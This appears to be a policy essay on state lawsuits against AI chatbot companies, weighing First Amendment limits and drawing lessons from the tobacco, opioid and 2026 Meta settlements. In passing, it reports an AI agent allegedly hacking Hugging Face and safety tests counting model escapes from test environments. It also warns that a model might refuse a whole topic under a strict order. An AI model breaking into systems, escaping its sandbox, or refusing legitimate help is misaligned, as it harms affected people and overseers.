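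Orders about design vary more in how much they restrict speech. A reminder to take a break after an hour does not restrict any subject or opinion. An age check can stop adults who won't show identification from using the product at all, and can keep teenagers from speech they have a right to receive. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages, but it relied on the states' power to keep sexual material from minors. ChatGPT mostly discusses subjects that minors may lawfully read about. A state would therefore find it easier to defend age checks on sexual role-play than on homework help.

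Design is also harder to separate from speech in a chatbot than on Instagram. A judge can evaluate endless scrolling without reading any posts, but sycophancy exists only in what the model writes. A useful test is whether a company could obey a court order without anyone examining the content of conversations. Orders to set a time limit or to let parents see how long a child has been online would pass. An order to stop agreeing with delusional users would fail, so a court would probably treat it as a restriction on content, even if the complaint calls sycophancy a design defect.

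Direct orders about what a model may say are the most likely to be struck down. Courts usually uphold a content-based restriction only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the evidence of harm was too weak. A ban on urging a suicidal child towards self-harm would be much more likely to survive than a ban on "harmful advice", which could cover a frank answer about contraception or a warning that a doctor is wrong.

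False factual answers are a difficult middle case. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who relied on its mushroom encyclopedia and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A chatbot company sued over bad medical advice will cite that case. The state can answer that a book gives every reader the same text, while a chatbot can tell a user who has reported taking a particular drug to take more of it.

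### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that these answers, which were opinions, were deceptive under the state's consumer law, and asked for internal records about how the companies shape their chatbots' responses.

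A ranking like this is an opinion. People can check whether Trump moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, but not how heavily that should weigh against something he said. Deception law requires a claim that could mislead someone about a fact, and the First Amendment gives political opinions its strongest protection. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court also held that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance, as an order to move Trump up the list would do.

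Missouri would have a better case if it targeted the advertising. Suppose a company promised that its chatbot had no political bias while secretly instructing it to rank one party's presidents last. The promise would be false, or at least misleading, and an attorney general could try to show that it affected which chatbot people chose. The court should order the company to drop the promise or disclose the instruction, but it should not rewrite the ranking, since a developer that openly sold a conservative or progressive chatbot would not have deceived anyone.

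The same rule would protect a company from a Democratic attorney general who disliked its chatbot's answers about abortion or climate policy. It does not protect an invented quotation or a false claim that a politician was convicted of a crime, because those are factual errors. A state would still have to show that its consumer law covers them.

### Limits on abusive investigations

An investigation can discourage speech even if the state never sues. In November 2023 the advocacy group Media Matters reported that X had placed advertisements next to antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, threatened a "thermonuclear" lawsuit. On the day X sued, Ken Paxton of Texas opened an investigation into Media Matters under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the law he later used against OpenAI. Bailey had already said his team was looking into the matter.

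Paxton demanded records of Media Matters' funding, internal operations and communications about Musk's purchase of X, although the group had no significant ties to Texas. Its journalists said they had begun to censor their own reporting. A federal judge blocked the demand, and an appeals court upheld the order in May 2025. Paxton had not disputed that his investigation was retaliatory, according to the appeals court's main opinion, *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (Edwards, 2025). Few attorneys general will leave that undisputed, so retaliation will usually be harder to prove. In October 2025 the same court refused, by two votes to one, to let the FTC enforce a similar demand against Media Matters, but the dissenting judge called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*.

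In 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge an attorney general's demand for information before a court enforces it. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. Lower courts threw out the group's challenge because no state court had yet ordered it to comply, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the demand itself injured the group by burdening its First Amendment rights. A promise to keep the names confidential did not remove the injury, because donors may not want even the government to know who they are, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's summary. The justices decided only that First Choice could sue, not whether the subpoena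 was lawful.

The decision would help a company more against Missouri's inquiry than against a demand for safety tests. A state that asks why a chatbot gives a certain political opinion is investigating the opinion. Records of how often a model escaped from its test environment don't reveal anyone's political associations, and handing them over is unlikely to discourage lawful speech. OpenAI could argue that Texas sued it to help Musk, who funded Paxton's Senate campaign, but it would need evidence that the state was punishing something OpenAI had said.

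A company is also less likely to stop a state once an enforcement case is under way. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, and the case includes claims about its chatbot, My AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). Snap (2025) asked a federal court to intervene, calling the state's plan an "end-run" around the earlier ruling against Utah's age-check law. The judge dismissed Snap's suit in March 2026 to avoid interfering with the state case, as Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026) reports. Snap can still raise its constitutional arguments, but only in state court.

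### How the current claims compare

The claims about OpenAI's own statements are the strongest against both defences, especially Arizona's allegations about human oversight and app-store ratings. These claims concern facts about a product, and a court could stop the deception without changing what ChatGPT writes. California's claims about the attack on Hugging Face are also strong against both defences, whatever their problems under nuisance law. Breaking into a computer is conduct, even if an agent does it by writing code, and no user's post caused the attack.

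Kentucky's claims about weak age checks and the use of children's data are fairly strong, as long as the state asks for measures that leave adults free to use the product. Pennsylvania also has a good case against characters that claim to hold medical licences, because a state can punish people who use false credentials to win a patient's trust.

The claims about sycophancy and emotional dependence are more vulnerable to these defences because their best evidence is what the chatbot said, much of which was lawful. The states could reduce this risk by focusing on company choices that do not depend on a particular message, such as rewarding a model for longer sessions or offering open-ended companions to young children.

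Florida's nuisance claim over mass shootings is weak if ChatGPT only supplied facts that anyone could find in a library. The ban Texas requests on all minors using ChatGPT would block much harmless speech. Its proposal for a court-appointed expert to approve new models is also open to challenge, because courts are deeply suspicious of any system in which speakers need official permission before they publish. Texas could partly answer this objection by having the expert review only dangers such as hacking, not the model's opinions. Florida's request that ChatGPT stop using the first person is probably the weakest, since it would control how the chatbot phrases even a correct answer to an adult's question about tax.

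## What the tobacco and opioid settlements required and achieved

A company can agree in a settlement to restrictions that a court could not impose. Cigarette makers agreed to give up billboards in their 1998 settlement, three years before the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor tobacco advertising, partly on First Amendment grounds. An AI company could likewise accept terms about what its chatbot says, even terms it would probably defeat in court. The tobacco and opioid settlements are the largest that state attorneys general have reached, and some of their terms worked much better than others.

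### How the states sued the cigarette makers

For decades smokers sued cigarette makers and almost always lost, often because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued on behalf of the state, which could not be blamed for that choice. He sought to recover what the state had spent treating poor smokers through Medicaid, a health insurance programme that the states and the federal government fund together. Other states copied the suit and added consumer protection and antitrust claims. More than 40 had sued by 1998, according to the opening recitals of the *Master Settlement Agreement*.

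In June 1997 the tobacco companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. The deal needed an act of Congress because it would have limited future lawsuits and confirmed the Food and Drug Administration's power over tobacco. The resulting bill failed in the Senate a year later. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for a combined total of roughly $40 billion.

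The other 46 states then negotiated a narrower agreement that did not need congressional approval. They signed it on 23 November 1998 with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The District of Columbia and five territories joined them. Both sides wanted to avoid the cost and uncertainty of more litigation, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). The agreement settled only the governments' claims, so smokers could still bring class actions.

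### What the companies agreed to

The companies agreed to pay the states every year, forever. Early estimates put the total at $206 billion for the first 25 years. The annual amount starts from a fixed sum, which has been $9 billion since 2018, and grows with inflation, by at least 3% a year. It then falls by 98% of any percentage drop in the companies' cigarette sales since 1997. Over 20 years, the minimum inflation adjustment would turn $9 billion into $16.3 billion, but if sales were half their 1997 level, the payment would be $8.3 billion. The companies divide the bill by market share, so it works much like a tax on each pack. By the end of 2016, the states had received more than $112 billion, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group.

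The conduct terms mostly concern marketing. Among other things, the companies may no longer:

- advertise on billboards or public transport
- use cartoon characters
- put cigarette brands on hats, T-shirts and most other merchandise
- sponsor concerts or the main team sports under a brand name
- hand out free samples where children are allowed

These bans still let the companies advertise in magazines, in shops, by post and on the internet. Philip Morris could keep using the Marlboro cowboy because the ban on cartoons did not cover him. A general clause forbade the companies to "take any action, directly or indirectly, to target youth", but it took a lawsuit to establish what that meant. California sued R.J. Reynolds over its magazine advertisements, and in 2002 a judge fined the company $20 million. He relied on figures showing that the advertisements reached teenagers about as often as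 the young adults they were meant for. The company settled for $17.25 million in 2004. A state that accused a chatbot company of targeting children could use records of who uses the product as similar evidence.

The agreement also dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, three industry bodies that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calls propaganda tools. It barred the companies from lobbying against eight kinds of tobacco control law, such as limits on children's access to vending machines. It also required them to create an indexed website of the documents they had produced in lawsuits and maintain it for ten years. They could withhold documents they claimed were legally privileged, and the agreement gave outsiders no new way to challenge those claims. Even so, the archive, now at the University of California, San Francisco,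 holds millions of documents and has supplied evidence for hundreds of studies.

The *Master Settlement Agreement* provides for an independent auditor, but the auditor only calculates the payments. The attorneys general had to check the companies' conduct themselves.

Smaller cigarette makers that did not sign owed the states nothing, so they could have undercut the companies that did. The agreement therefore lets the signing companies pay a state less if they lose market share to nonsigners, unless the state passes and enforces a law that makes nonsigners pay too. The model version of this law requires a nonsigner to put into escrow the amount it would owe on its cigarette sales if it had signed. The state can draw on the account only if it wins a judgment or settlement against that company. The company gets any remaining money back after 25 years, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids explains.

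Every state in the agreement passed such a law. Legislators were free to refuse, but an analysis for the Alaska Legislature (1999) estimated that refusing could cost the state 65% of its payments. Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, told the North Dakota House Finance and Taxation Committee (1999) that the payments could fall to zero without the law.

### What happened to youth smoking

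In the national school survey run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, after rising for most of the 1990s. It is hard to tell what caused the decline, because the settlement made several changes at once and states were also raising tobacco taxes.

Higher prices probably explain a large part of the fall in teenage smoking. When the agreement was signed, the biggest companies raised the price of a pack, then roughly $2, by 45 cents. The economist Jonathan Gruber estimated in *Youth Smoking in the U.S.* (2000) that a 10% price rise reduces smoking among older teenagers by nearly 7%. By that estimate, the 45-cent increase would have cut teenage smoking by about 15%. It actually fell by about 40%, and later tax and price rises would account for some of the difference.

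The advertising bans seem to have done less. In *The Master Settlement Agreement with the Tobacco Industry and Cigarette Advertising in Magazines* (2001), Charles King and Michael Siegel found that the companies spent about as much on advertising youth brands in youth-oriented magazines in 2000 as they had in 1998. Magazine advertisements for those brands still reached more than 80% of young Americans, an average of 17 times each. According to the FTC, the industry's total marketing budget rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.2 billion in 2003. Most of the 2003 money went to discounts, which partly offset the price rise.

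Advertising against smoking has better evidence behind it. The agreement required the companies to pay $300 million a year for five years to a new foundation, which ran a campaign called "truth". Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared media markets where young people had seen more or less of the campaign, and attributed about 22% of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to it. The markets may have differed in other ways, so this figure is less certain than one from an experiment. The agreement also forbade the foundation to vilify the companies, and they used that clause to try to stop some of the advertisements.

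The states spent little of their own money on prevention, because the agreement did not require them to. In the 2024 fiscal year they were due to collect $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes and to spend 2.8% of it on preventing smoking and helping smokers quit, according to a report by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. That amount is less than a quarter of what the CDC recommends. Even without counting the taxes, prevention spending would be only about a tenth of the settlement payments.

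### The opioid settlements

More than a million Americans have died of opioid overdoses since 1999. From about 2017, states and thousands of cities and counties sued the companies that made, shipped, sold or promoted prescription opioids. Courts disagreed about whether public nuisance law covered these businesses, so both sides had a reason to settle. In July 2021, Johnson & Johnson and the three largest drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), agreed to a national settlement. Pharmacy chains and other manufacturers settled later. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025).

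| Companies | Most they will pay | Main conduct terms |
|---|---|---|
| Three distributors | $21 billion over 18 years | detect suspicious orders and fund a shared data clearinghouse |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion over 9 years | stop making and selling opioids |
| Teva and Allergan | $6.3 billion | restrict promotion; Allergan also stops selling opioids until 2033 |
| Walgreens, CVS, Walmart and Kroger | $14.4 billion | check prescriptions for warning signs and keep an independent compliance department |
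| McKinsey, a consulting firm | about $800 million | take no more work promoting opioids and publish documents |
| Purdue Pharma and its owners, the Sackler family | $7.4 billion | the family gives up the company |

Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, took the longest to settle. It filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and its first plan would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits although they had not filed for bankruptcy. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that protection because some creditors had not agreed to it. Purdue's cases settled in November 2025, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid Litigation and Opioid Settlement Funds*. Kentucky could face similar delays now that Character Technologies is bankrupt.

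The deals have not fully ended the litigation. In October 2026 the grocery chain Albertsons agreed to a $773 million multistate settlement (Davidson, *Texas part of $773M opioid settlement with Albertsons*, 2026). A settlement with the states also does not protect a company from federal prosecutors. The same month, CVS agreed to pay the federal government $315 million over its opioid prescriptions (PBS News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026).

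### How the distributors' terms work

The distributor agreement is the closest precedent for oversight of AI companies, because it regulates a continuing business and is designed to detect danger early. Its conduct terms last ten years and fill 54 pages in an exhibit called *Injunctive Relief* (2022).

The opioid settlement terms require each company to have a chief diversion control officer, who runs the programme that looks for signs of diversion, meaning the movement of drugs to illegal users. Sales staff cannot set a pharmacy's order limits, decide whether to stop supplying it, or influence the pay or promotion of compliance staff. A salesperson's pay cannot fall because the compliance team stopped supplying a customer. A committee of executives reports to the board every quarter, and employees and customers can report problems to an anonymous hotline. The pay rules leave a gap, because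 they ban commission for meeting opioid sales targets but allow bonuses based on total sales, which include opioids.

Each distributor then sets a threshold for how much of a drug each pharmacy may buy in a given period. It must also look for red flags and report suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones.

The thresholds have an obvious weakness, which is that a pharmacy can divide its orders among three distributors and stay under the limit at each. The clearinghouse exists to close this loophole. Attorneys general from 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories agreed to it, according to the National Opioid Settlement (2022), which published the call for companies to build it. The plan has several steps:

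- An outside vendor collects sales data from the three distributors. State officials can search the data freely, while each distributor sees a pharmacy's total orders but not which competitor filled them.
- The vendor adds data from other distributors and from pharmacies, and looks for doctors and pharmacies with suspicious patterns.
- The clearinghouse may eventually set thresholds itself and block orders before they ship. Each distributor can refuse to take part in this last step.

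The states and the companies appoint equal numbers of members to the panel that oversees the clearinghouse. The three distributors together pay $7.5 million a year for the first two years and $3 million a year for the next eight, a total of $39 million. The attorneys general also promised that if ten or more of them settled with a national pharmacy chain, they would require the chain to join the clearinghouse. This is a clever way to expand a voluntary data system, because each such settlement adds another company.

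An independent monitor checks whether the distributors comply with the terms. Each side nominates three candidates and can veto the other's, and the states choose from those who remain. Together, the companies pay the monitor up to $3 million a year, which an arbitration panel can raise to $5 million. Every year the monitor reviews a sample of customer files at each company, including orders shipped despite exceeding a threshold, and the company's policies on thresholds, red flags and pay.

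The monitor's independence has limits. Each distributor proposes how many files to review, though the monitor picks which ones, and the distributor sees a draft of the report before the states do. The monitor must keep the distributor's confidential information secret. It also judges each distributor by that distributor's own policies, so one with a weak policy may pass a review that one with a stricter policy would fail. The monitor serves for only five years, half the length of the conduct terms. The states and distributors must discuss how to continue enforcement afterwards, but they don't have to agree.

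If a state suspects a violation, it must normally go through the following steps before it sues.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company answers the state's notice | 30 days |
| Company, state and monitor meet | 15 days or more after the answer |
| Monitor decides whether the problem continues | 30 days |
| Company writes a corrective plan | 30 days, or up to 90 with an extension |
| Monitor discusses the plan with both sides | 10 working days |
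| Monitor adopts or changes the plan | 30 days |
| Company starts to follow it | 5 working days |

If everyone used the full time allowed without an extension and the meeting took place on the earliest day, the company would start fixing the problem after about five months. Either side could then ask a committee of six states to review the plan. A state can skip the process if there is an immediate threat to health or safety. Without that exception, a company might replace a chatbot's model before a similar procedure ended.

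### Documents and spending

The opioid settlements led to a public archive of company documents modeled on the tobacco archive, run by the University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University. McKinsey and the advertising group Publicis had to disclose documents about their work for opioid makers, and McKinsey also had to adopt a plan for keeping its records. A former senior partner at McKinsey later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for deleting records of the firm's work for Purdue. The equivalent documents at an AI company would be test results and staff discussions about known dangers, which the company may routinely delete unless required to keep them.

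The states tried to avoid repeating their mistake with the tobacco money. Under the 2021 and 2022 deals, state and local governments must spend at least 85% of the money paid directly to them on reducing the harm from opioids, according to the National Opioid Settlement. The agreements list suitable programmes, including treatment and drugs that reverse overdoses, and each state has an advisory committee. But the Congressional Research Service found that some states published nothing about their spending, and that it was unclear whether the federal government could supervise it.

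Journalists have done much of the checking instead. KFF Health News and two partners found more than 17,500 uses of settlement money in 2025, covering about $3.7 billion that governments had spent or committed. Pattani (2026), in *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness*, describes a Connecticut housing programme for people with addictions that received $58.6 million. The programme helped a man who had spent decades on the street or in jail move into his own flat. New Brunswick, New Jersey, spent $520,000 on "homeless services" and did not explain how they related to addiction.

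Some purchases were much harder to defend. *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026) lists $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, and $36,200 for a pickleball court in Gilmer County, West Virginia. Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20% of the money, and they spent millions on police equipment and technology, according to *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026). The street lighting and the pickleball court together cost about 0.005% of the year's total, so they are weak evidence of how governments spent most of it.

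A subtler problem is that settlement money can replace ordinary spending. If a city uses the settlement to pay for an existing clinic and spends the tax money it saves on roads, it has technically followed the rule without treating anyone new. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a dispute over this in Washington, D.C.'s 2027 budget. In New York, it was unclear which agency should act as watchdog, and *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) calls the spending rules loose suggestions. The 85% rule is still a clear improvement on the tobacco agreement, which had no such rule.

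### Whether the opioid terms reduced harm

The conduct terms came too late to prevent most of the damage from prescription opioids. Doctors' opioid prescribing peaked in 2012 and had fallen by nearly half by 2020, before the distributors settled. By then most of the deaths were caused by illegal fentanyl, which distributors' thresholds could not stop. Opioid deaths fell slightly in 2023 and continued to fall in 2024, but there is no good reason to credit the distributor agreement with much of the decline.

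It is also unclear how well the clearinghouse works. McKesson writes on its website that it "will be used" to analyse data. The page is undated but uses AmerisourceBergen's new name, Cencora, so it must be from 2023 or later. An old web page is weak evidence that the project is late, but the public should be able to learn whether a system central to a $21 billion settlement is running, and how many suspicious orders it has caught.

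The thresholds reportedly made some pharmacies reluctant to order buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, because it is itself an opioid and large orders might look suspicious. Medical Xpress (2023) also noted that the new business practices had unintended consequences. The drafters had foreseen the danger and included a sentence telling distributors to consider access to addiction treatment when they add drugs to their list of those most often diverted, but this was apparently not enough. A chatbot company under a strict order about suicide might similarly make its model refuse to discuss the subject at all, which would fail some of the people the order was meant to protect. To detect this, the state would need to count unhelpful refusals as well as harmful answers.

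### Regulation by litigation

Critics of the tobacco settlement, such as the political scientist Martha Derthick in *Up in Smoke* (2002), argue that the states used lawsuits to make rules that only legislatures should make. A few attorneys general, private lawyers and company executives negotiated the deal in private, whereas legislators debate in public and have to compromise. Other states had less than a week to decide whether to join. Derthick also thought ordinary politics had been working reasonably well. Congress had required warning labels and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, many states had raised taxes, and the share of adults who smoked had fallen from 42% in 1965 to about 25% in 1997.

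W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who had testified for the tobacco industry, argued in *Smoke-Filled Rooms* (2002) that the payments were in effect a cigarette tax that no legislature had voted for, and that smokers, not shareholders, paid it. He also calculated that smokers cost governments less over their lifetimes than non-smokers, because they die earlier and collect less in pensions and nursing care. This calculation is a serious objection to the theory that the states were recovering a loss, but it is a bad argument for leaving smoking alone, since the early deaths are the main harm.

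Paul Nolette's *Federalism on Trial* (2015) shows that after tobacco, attorneys general went on to use coordinated lawsuits to make national policy on other subjects, including drug pricing and pollution. A multistate settlement can govern a company's business everywhere, including in states whose voters elected none of the officials who negotiated it.

The escrow laws support the critics' argument. Lawmakers in Alaska and North Dakota did vote on them, but others had written the text, and the lawmakers voted under the threat of losing millions of dollars. The signing companies also benefited, because the laws protected them from cheaper competitors.

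States also came to depend on cigarette sales. Some borrowed against their future payments, and Washington State's Tobacco Settlement Authority told investors that repayment of its 2018 bonds depended partly on how many cigarettes Americans would smoke. At the North Dakota hearing in 1999, a legislator asked whether there would be no money if virtually everyone quit, and Heitkamp replied, "That is right." The conflict of interest became plain in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and more than 30 attorneys general asked the court for a smaller bond.

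Defenders of the settlements usually reply that legislatures had failed to act. Congress had considered a national tobacco law in 1998 and dropped it. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration had no power over tobacco, and Congress did not grant that power until 2009. Without the settlement, children would have waited 11 more years for most of its marketing limits. The law professor Timothy Lytton argues more broadly in *Using Tort Litigation to Enhance Regulatory Policy Making* (2008) that lawsuits can reveal hidden information and put neglected problems on legislators' agendas. The tobacco archive is a good example, because no legislature had obtained anything like it.

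The tobacco settlement achieved things that Congress would not, but it did nothing about second-hand smoke or warning labels, which needed legislation. The case for AI lawsuits is strong while Congress has passed no general safety law, but it is weaker in a state like California, whose legislature has acted. It is easier to keep states from depending on a company's sales for their settlement payments. The opioid distributors owe fixed maximum sums that don't rise when they ship more pills, so a state gains nothing from higher opioid sales. An AI settlement should use fixed sums too, because payments that rose with the number of ChatGPT subscribers would give states a financial reason to want more of them.

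### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cigarettes changed little in the 20 years after the tobacco settlement, so its ban on cartoon advertising still made sense. But the settlement put no specific limits on internet advertising and did not cover e-cigarettes, so the states had to bring new cases against Juul over its marketing to teenagers. AI companies release new models every few months, so a term about one model's flattering tone could be out of date before a court approved it. Internal rules like the opioid distributors' would last much longer because they concern who makes decisions and how the company pays its staff. For example, a rule that an AI company's sales team may not overrule its safety team would still apply after the company replaced its models.

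Because AI models change rapidly, it is also risky for a state to give up future claims. In the tobacco agreement, the states gave up many claims about the health effects of cigarettes the companies had not yet sold, though they kept the right to bring ordinary consumer protection and fraud cases. This was tolerable because the effects of cigarettes were well known. A state that gave an AI company the same release would give up claims about models that nobody has built or tested.

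The harm from AI is also much harder to count. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year in the 1990s, and economists could estimate a state's extra Medicaid costs without proving what had made any particular patient ill. In the opioid cases, a federal database showed how many pills each distributor had shipped to each pharmacy. Nothing comparable exists for chatbots. About 7,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 die by suicide each year. If chatbots caused 1% of those deaths, the national figures would not reveal it, because the total can easily change by 70 from year to year by chance. An attorney general therefore can't claim public costs from OpenAI as Mississippi did from the cigarette makers.

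Evidence about individual victims is far better for chatbots than it was for tobacco. Nobody recorded which billboard persuaded a teenager to smoke, but a chatbot company may have every word of a conversation that led to a death. States could turn such records into statistics with a system like the opioid clearinghouse. Several developers could report serious incidents in a common format, with users' names removed, so that officials could see patterns that no single company would notice.

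The last difference is the number of sellers. Four companies sold nearly all American cigarettes in 1998, and three distributors shipped most of the country's prescription drugs. A small number of companies also run the most popular chatbots, so agreements with them could cover most of the conversations that teenagers have with AI. But anyone can download some AI models and run them without the developer's permission. Escrow worked for cigarettes because states already counted packs to tax them, but nobody counts the copies of a free model, and its developer may have no office or customers in the United States.

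Strict terms for the large companies could therefore push some users towards models with no safeguards, just as the cigarette makers that signed the agreement lost customers to cheaper brands. A criminal who wants help with hacking is more likely to switch than a lonely 13-year-old, who will probably use whatever app is popular at school. States could still sue businesses that sell access to a downloadable model, but they would have very little power over a copy on someone's own computer.

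## The 2026 Meta settlement and the other social media cases

In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled most of the states' claims that its apps harm young people. The deal is a closer precedent for AI companies than the tobacco and opioid agreements, because it governs how software treats teenagers and how the company identifies them. It is too new to have shown results, since Meta has until late February 2027 to make most of the product changes.

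### From the investigation to the settlement

Nearly every attorney general in the country joined an investigation of social media companies that began in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. On 24 October 2023 a large group of them sued Meta together in a federal court in California. They accused the company of using its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people, according to a joint motion by the two sides published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2026). Massachusetts, Tennessee and some other states sued in their own courts instead.

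The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let most of the case proceed. A bellwether trial, a test case whose result helps both sides value the remaining ones, opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The plaintiffs were California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the trial was expected to last through October and that Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, was an early witness. Tennessee was already four weeks into its own trial in Nashville, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

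Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge signed the consent judgment the same day the two sides asked her to, and that it took effect the next day. The settlement does not resolve the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts.

Fifty-one attorneys general settled with Meta, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) by the internet law scholar Daphne Keller. They represent 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Keller names Texas, New Mexico and Florida as the states that stayed out. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also gives the number as 51. Bansal and Hendrix count 52, perhaps because they include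 Texas, which made its own deal with Meta.

### What Meta pays

Meta must pay the 51 governments at least $12 billion over ten years. The states can spend the money on after-school programmes, youth mental health services and similar projects. Shares average about $235 million but vary widely. Tennessee's is $751.9 million, which its attorney general says will go into a new fund for youth mental health and safety.

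Meta owes roughly another $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by "substantively equivalent obligations" towards teenagers and take on comparable payments. This would also trigger a second phase of product changes, in which Meta must block teenagers for longer at night and tighten their daily time limit. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, Meta can undo some of its safety features sooner if YouTube and TikTok do not take on similar obligations.

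| | If the competitors accept equivalent terms | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's payments | about $17 billion | about $12 billion |
| Night block | longer | as first agreed |
| Daily time limit | tighter than two hours | two hours |
| How long the limits last | as first agreed | some may end sooner |

Meta agreed to pay more if its competitors face the same rules. Without such rules, a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and Meta loses the advertising revenue. Meta may have decided that having its competitors under the same rules was worth $5 billion, or that the condition was unlikely to be met.

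News reports also give a total of $18 billion, which includes a separate $1 billion settlement with Texas, as AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. Most of the 51 attorneys general will also divide $459 million for settling older privacy claims from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

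These sums are large for the states but small for Meta. If Meta paid $17 billion in equal annual installments over ten years, each $1.7 billion payment would be slightly less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. A Fortune commentary (2026) therefore argues that the design terms matter more than the money.

### Limits on how teenagers use the apps

The judgment changes what teenagers see and how long they can stay:

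- Facebook and Instagram cut teenagers off after two hours a day.
- The apps block them at night by default and mute notifications during school hours.
- Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed that is not personalised.
- The apps hide the number of likes and reactions on posts by default.
- Meta must remove certain filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- "Productive pause" prompts interrupt long sessions, and parents get more controls.

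Some of these terms are much stronger than others. According to Meta (2026), teenagers cannot turn off the time limit. The feed term only lets them opt out of the personalised feed, so a 14-year-old who never opens the settings will keep the feed that the states blamed for compulsive use. Most people leave defaults alone, as companies know, so a safe default usually protects more of them than a new option does.

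Even the two-hour limit will not affect most teenagers on an ordinary day. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, 1.5 on TikTok and 1.9 on YouTube. The limit will mostly affect heavy users, who also have the strongest reason to get around it by opening a second account or claiming to be 18.

Some discouraging evidence comes from China, which in 2019 limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy gaming had fallen (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Their data did not separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. The study still suggests that the states should measure whether teenagers spend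 less time online, as well as whether Meta has switched the limit on.

A new research foundation could help with that. Meta must give it data about consenting users so that outside researchers can study how social media affects well-being. This is a real gain, because Meta sharply reduced its own research and data sharing after the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents in 2021. But users who consent may differ from those who refuse. If teenagers who hide their use from their parents rarely consent, researchers will learn least about a group they particularly want to study.

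### Telling children from adults

None of these limits works if Meta mistakes a teenager for an adult. Within a year, Meta must be able to tell users under 13, teenagers and adults apart with set levels of accuracy. The judgment puts numerical ceilings on errors, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. These ceilings are much more demanding than a promise to take "reasonable steps", because an auditor can check Meta's error rate against them.

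The settlement needs separate limits on how often a system mistakes teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers. Suppose a state has 400,000 teenage users and 4 million adult users. A system that labelled everyone an adult would be right 91% of the time, so it would meet a requirement of 90% overall accuracy without protecting any teenagers. With a 5% limit on each kind of mistake, a system could still miss 20,000 teenagers and wrongly restrict 200,000 adults, who would have to prove their age to regain full access.

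| Hypothetical result | Teenagers treated as adults | Adults treated as teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone labelled an adult | 400,000 | 0 |
| 5% error in each group | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 10% of teenagers missed, 1% of adults restricted | 40,000 | 40,000 |

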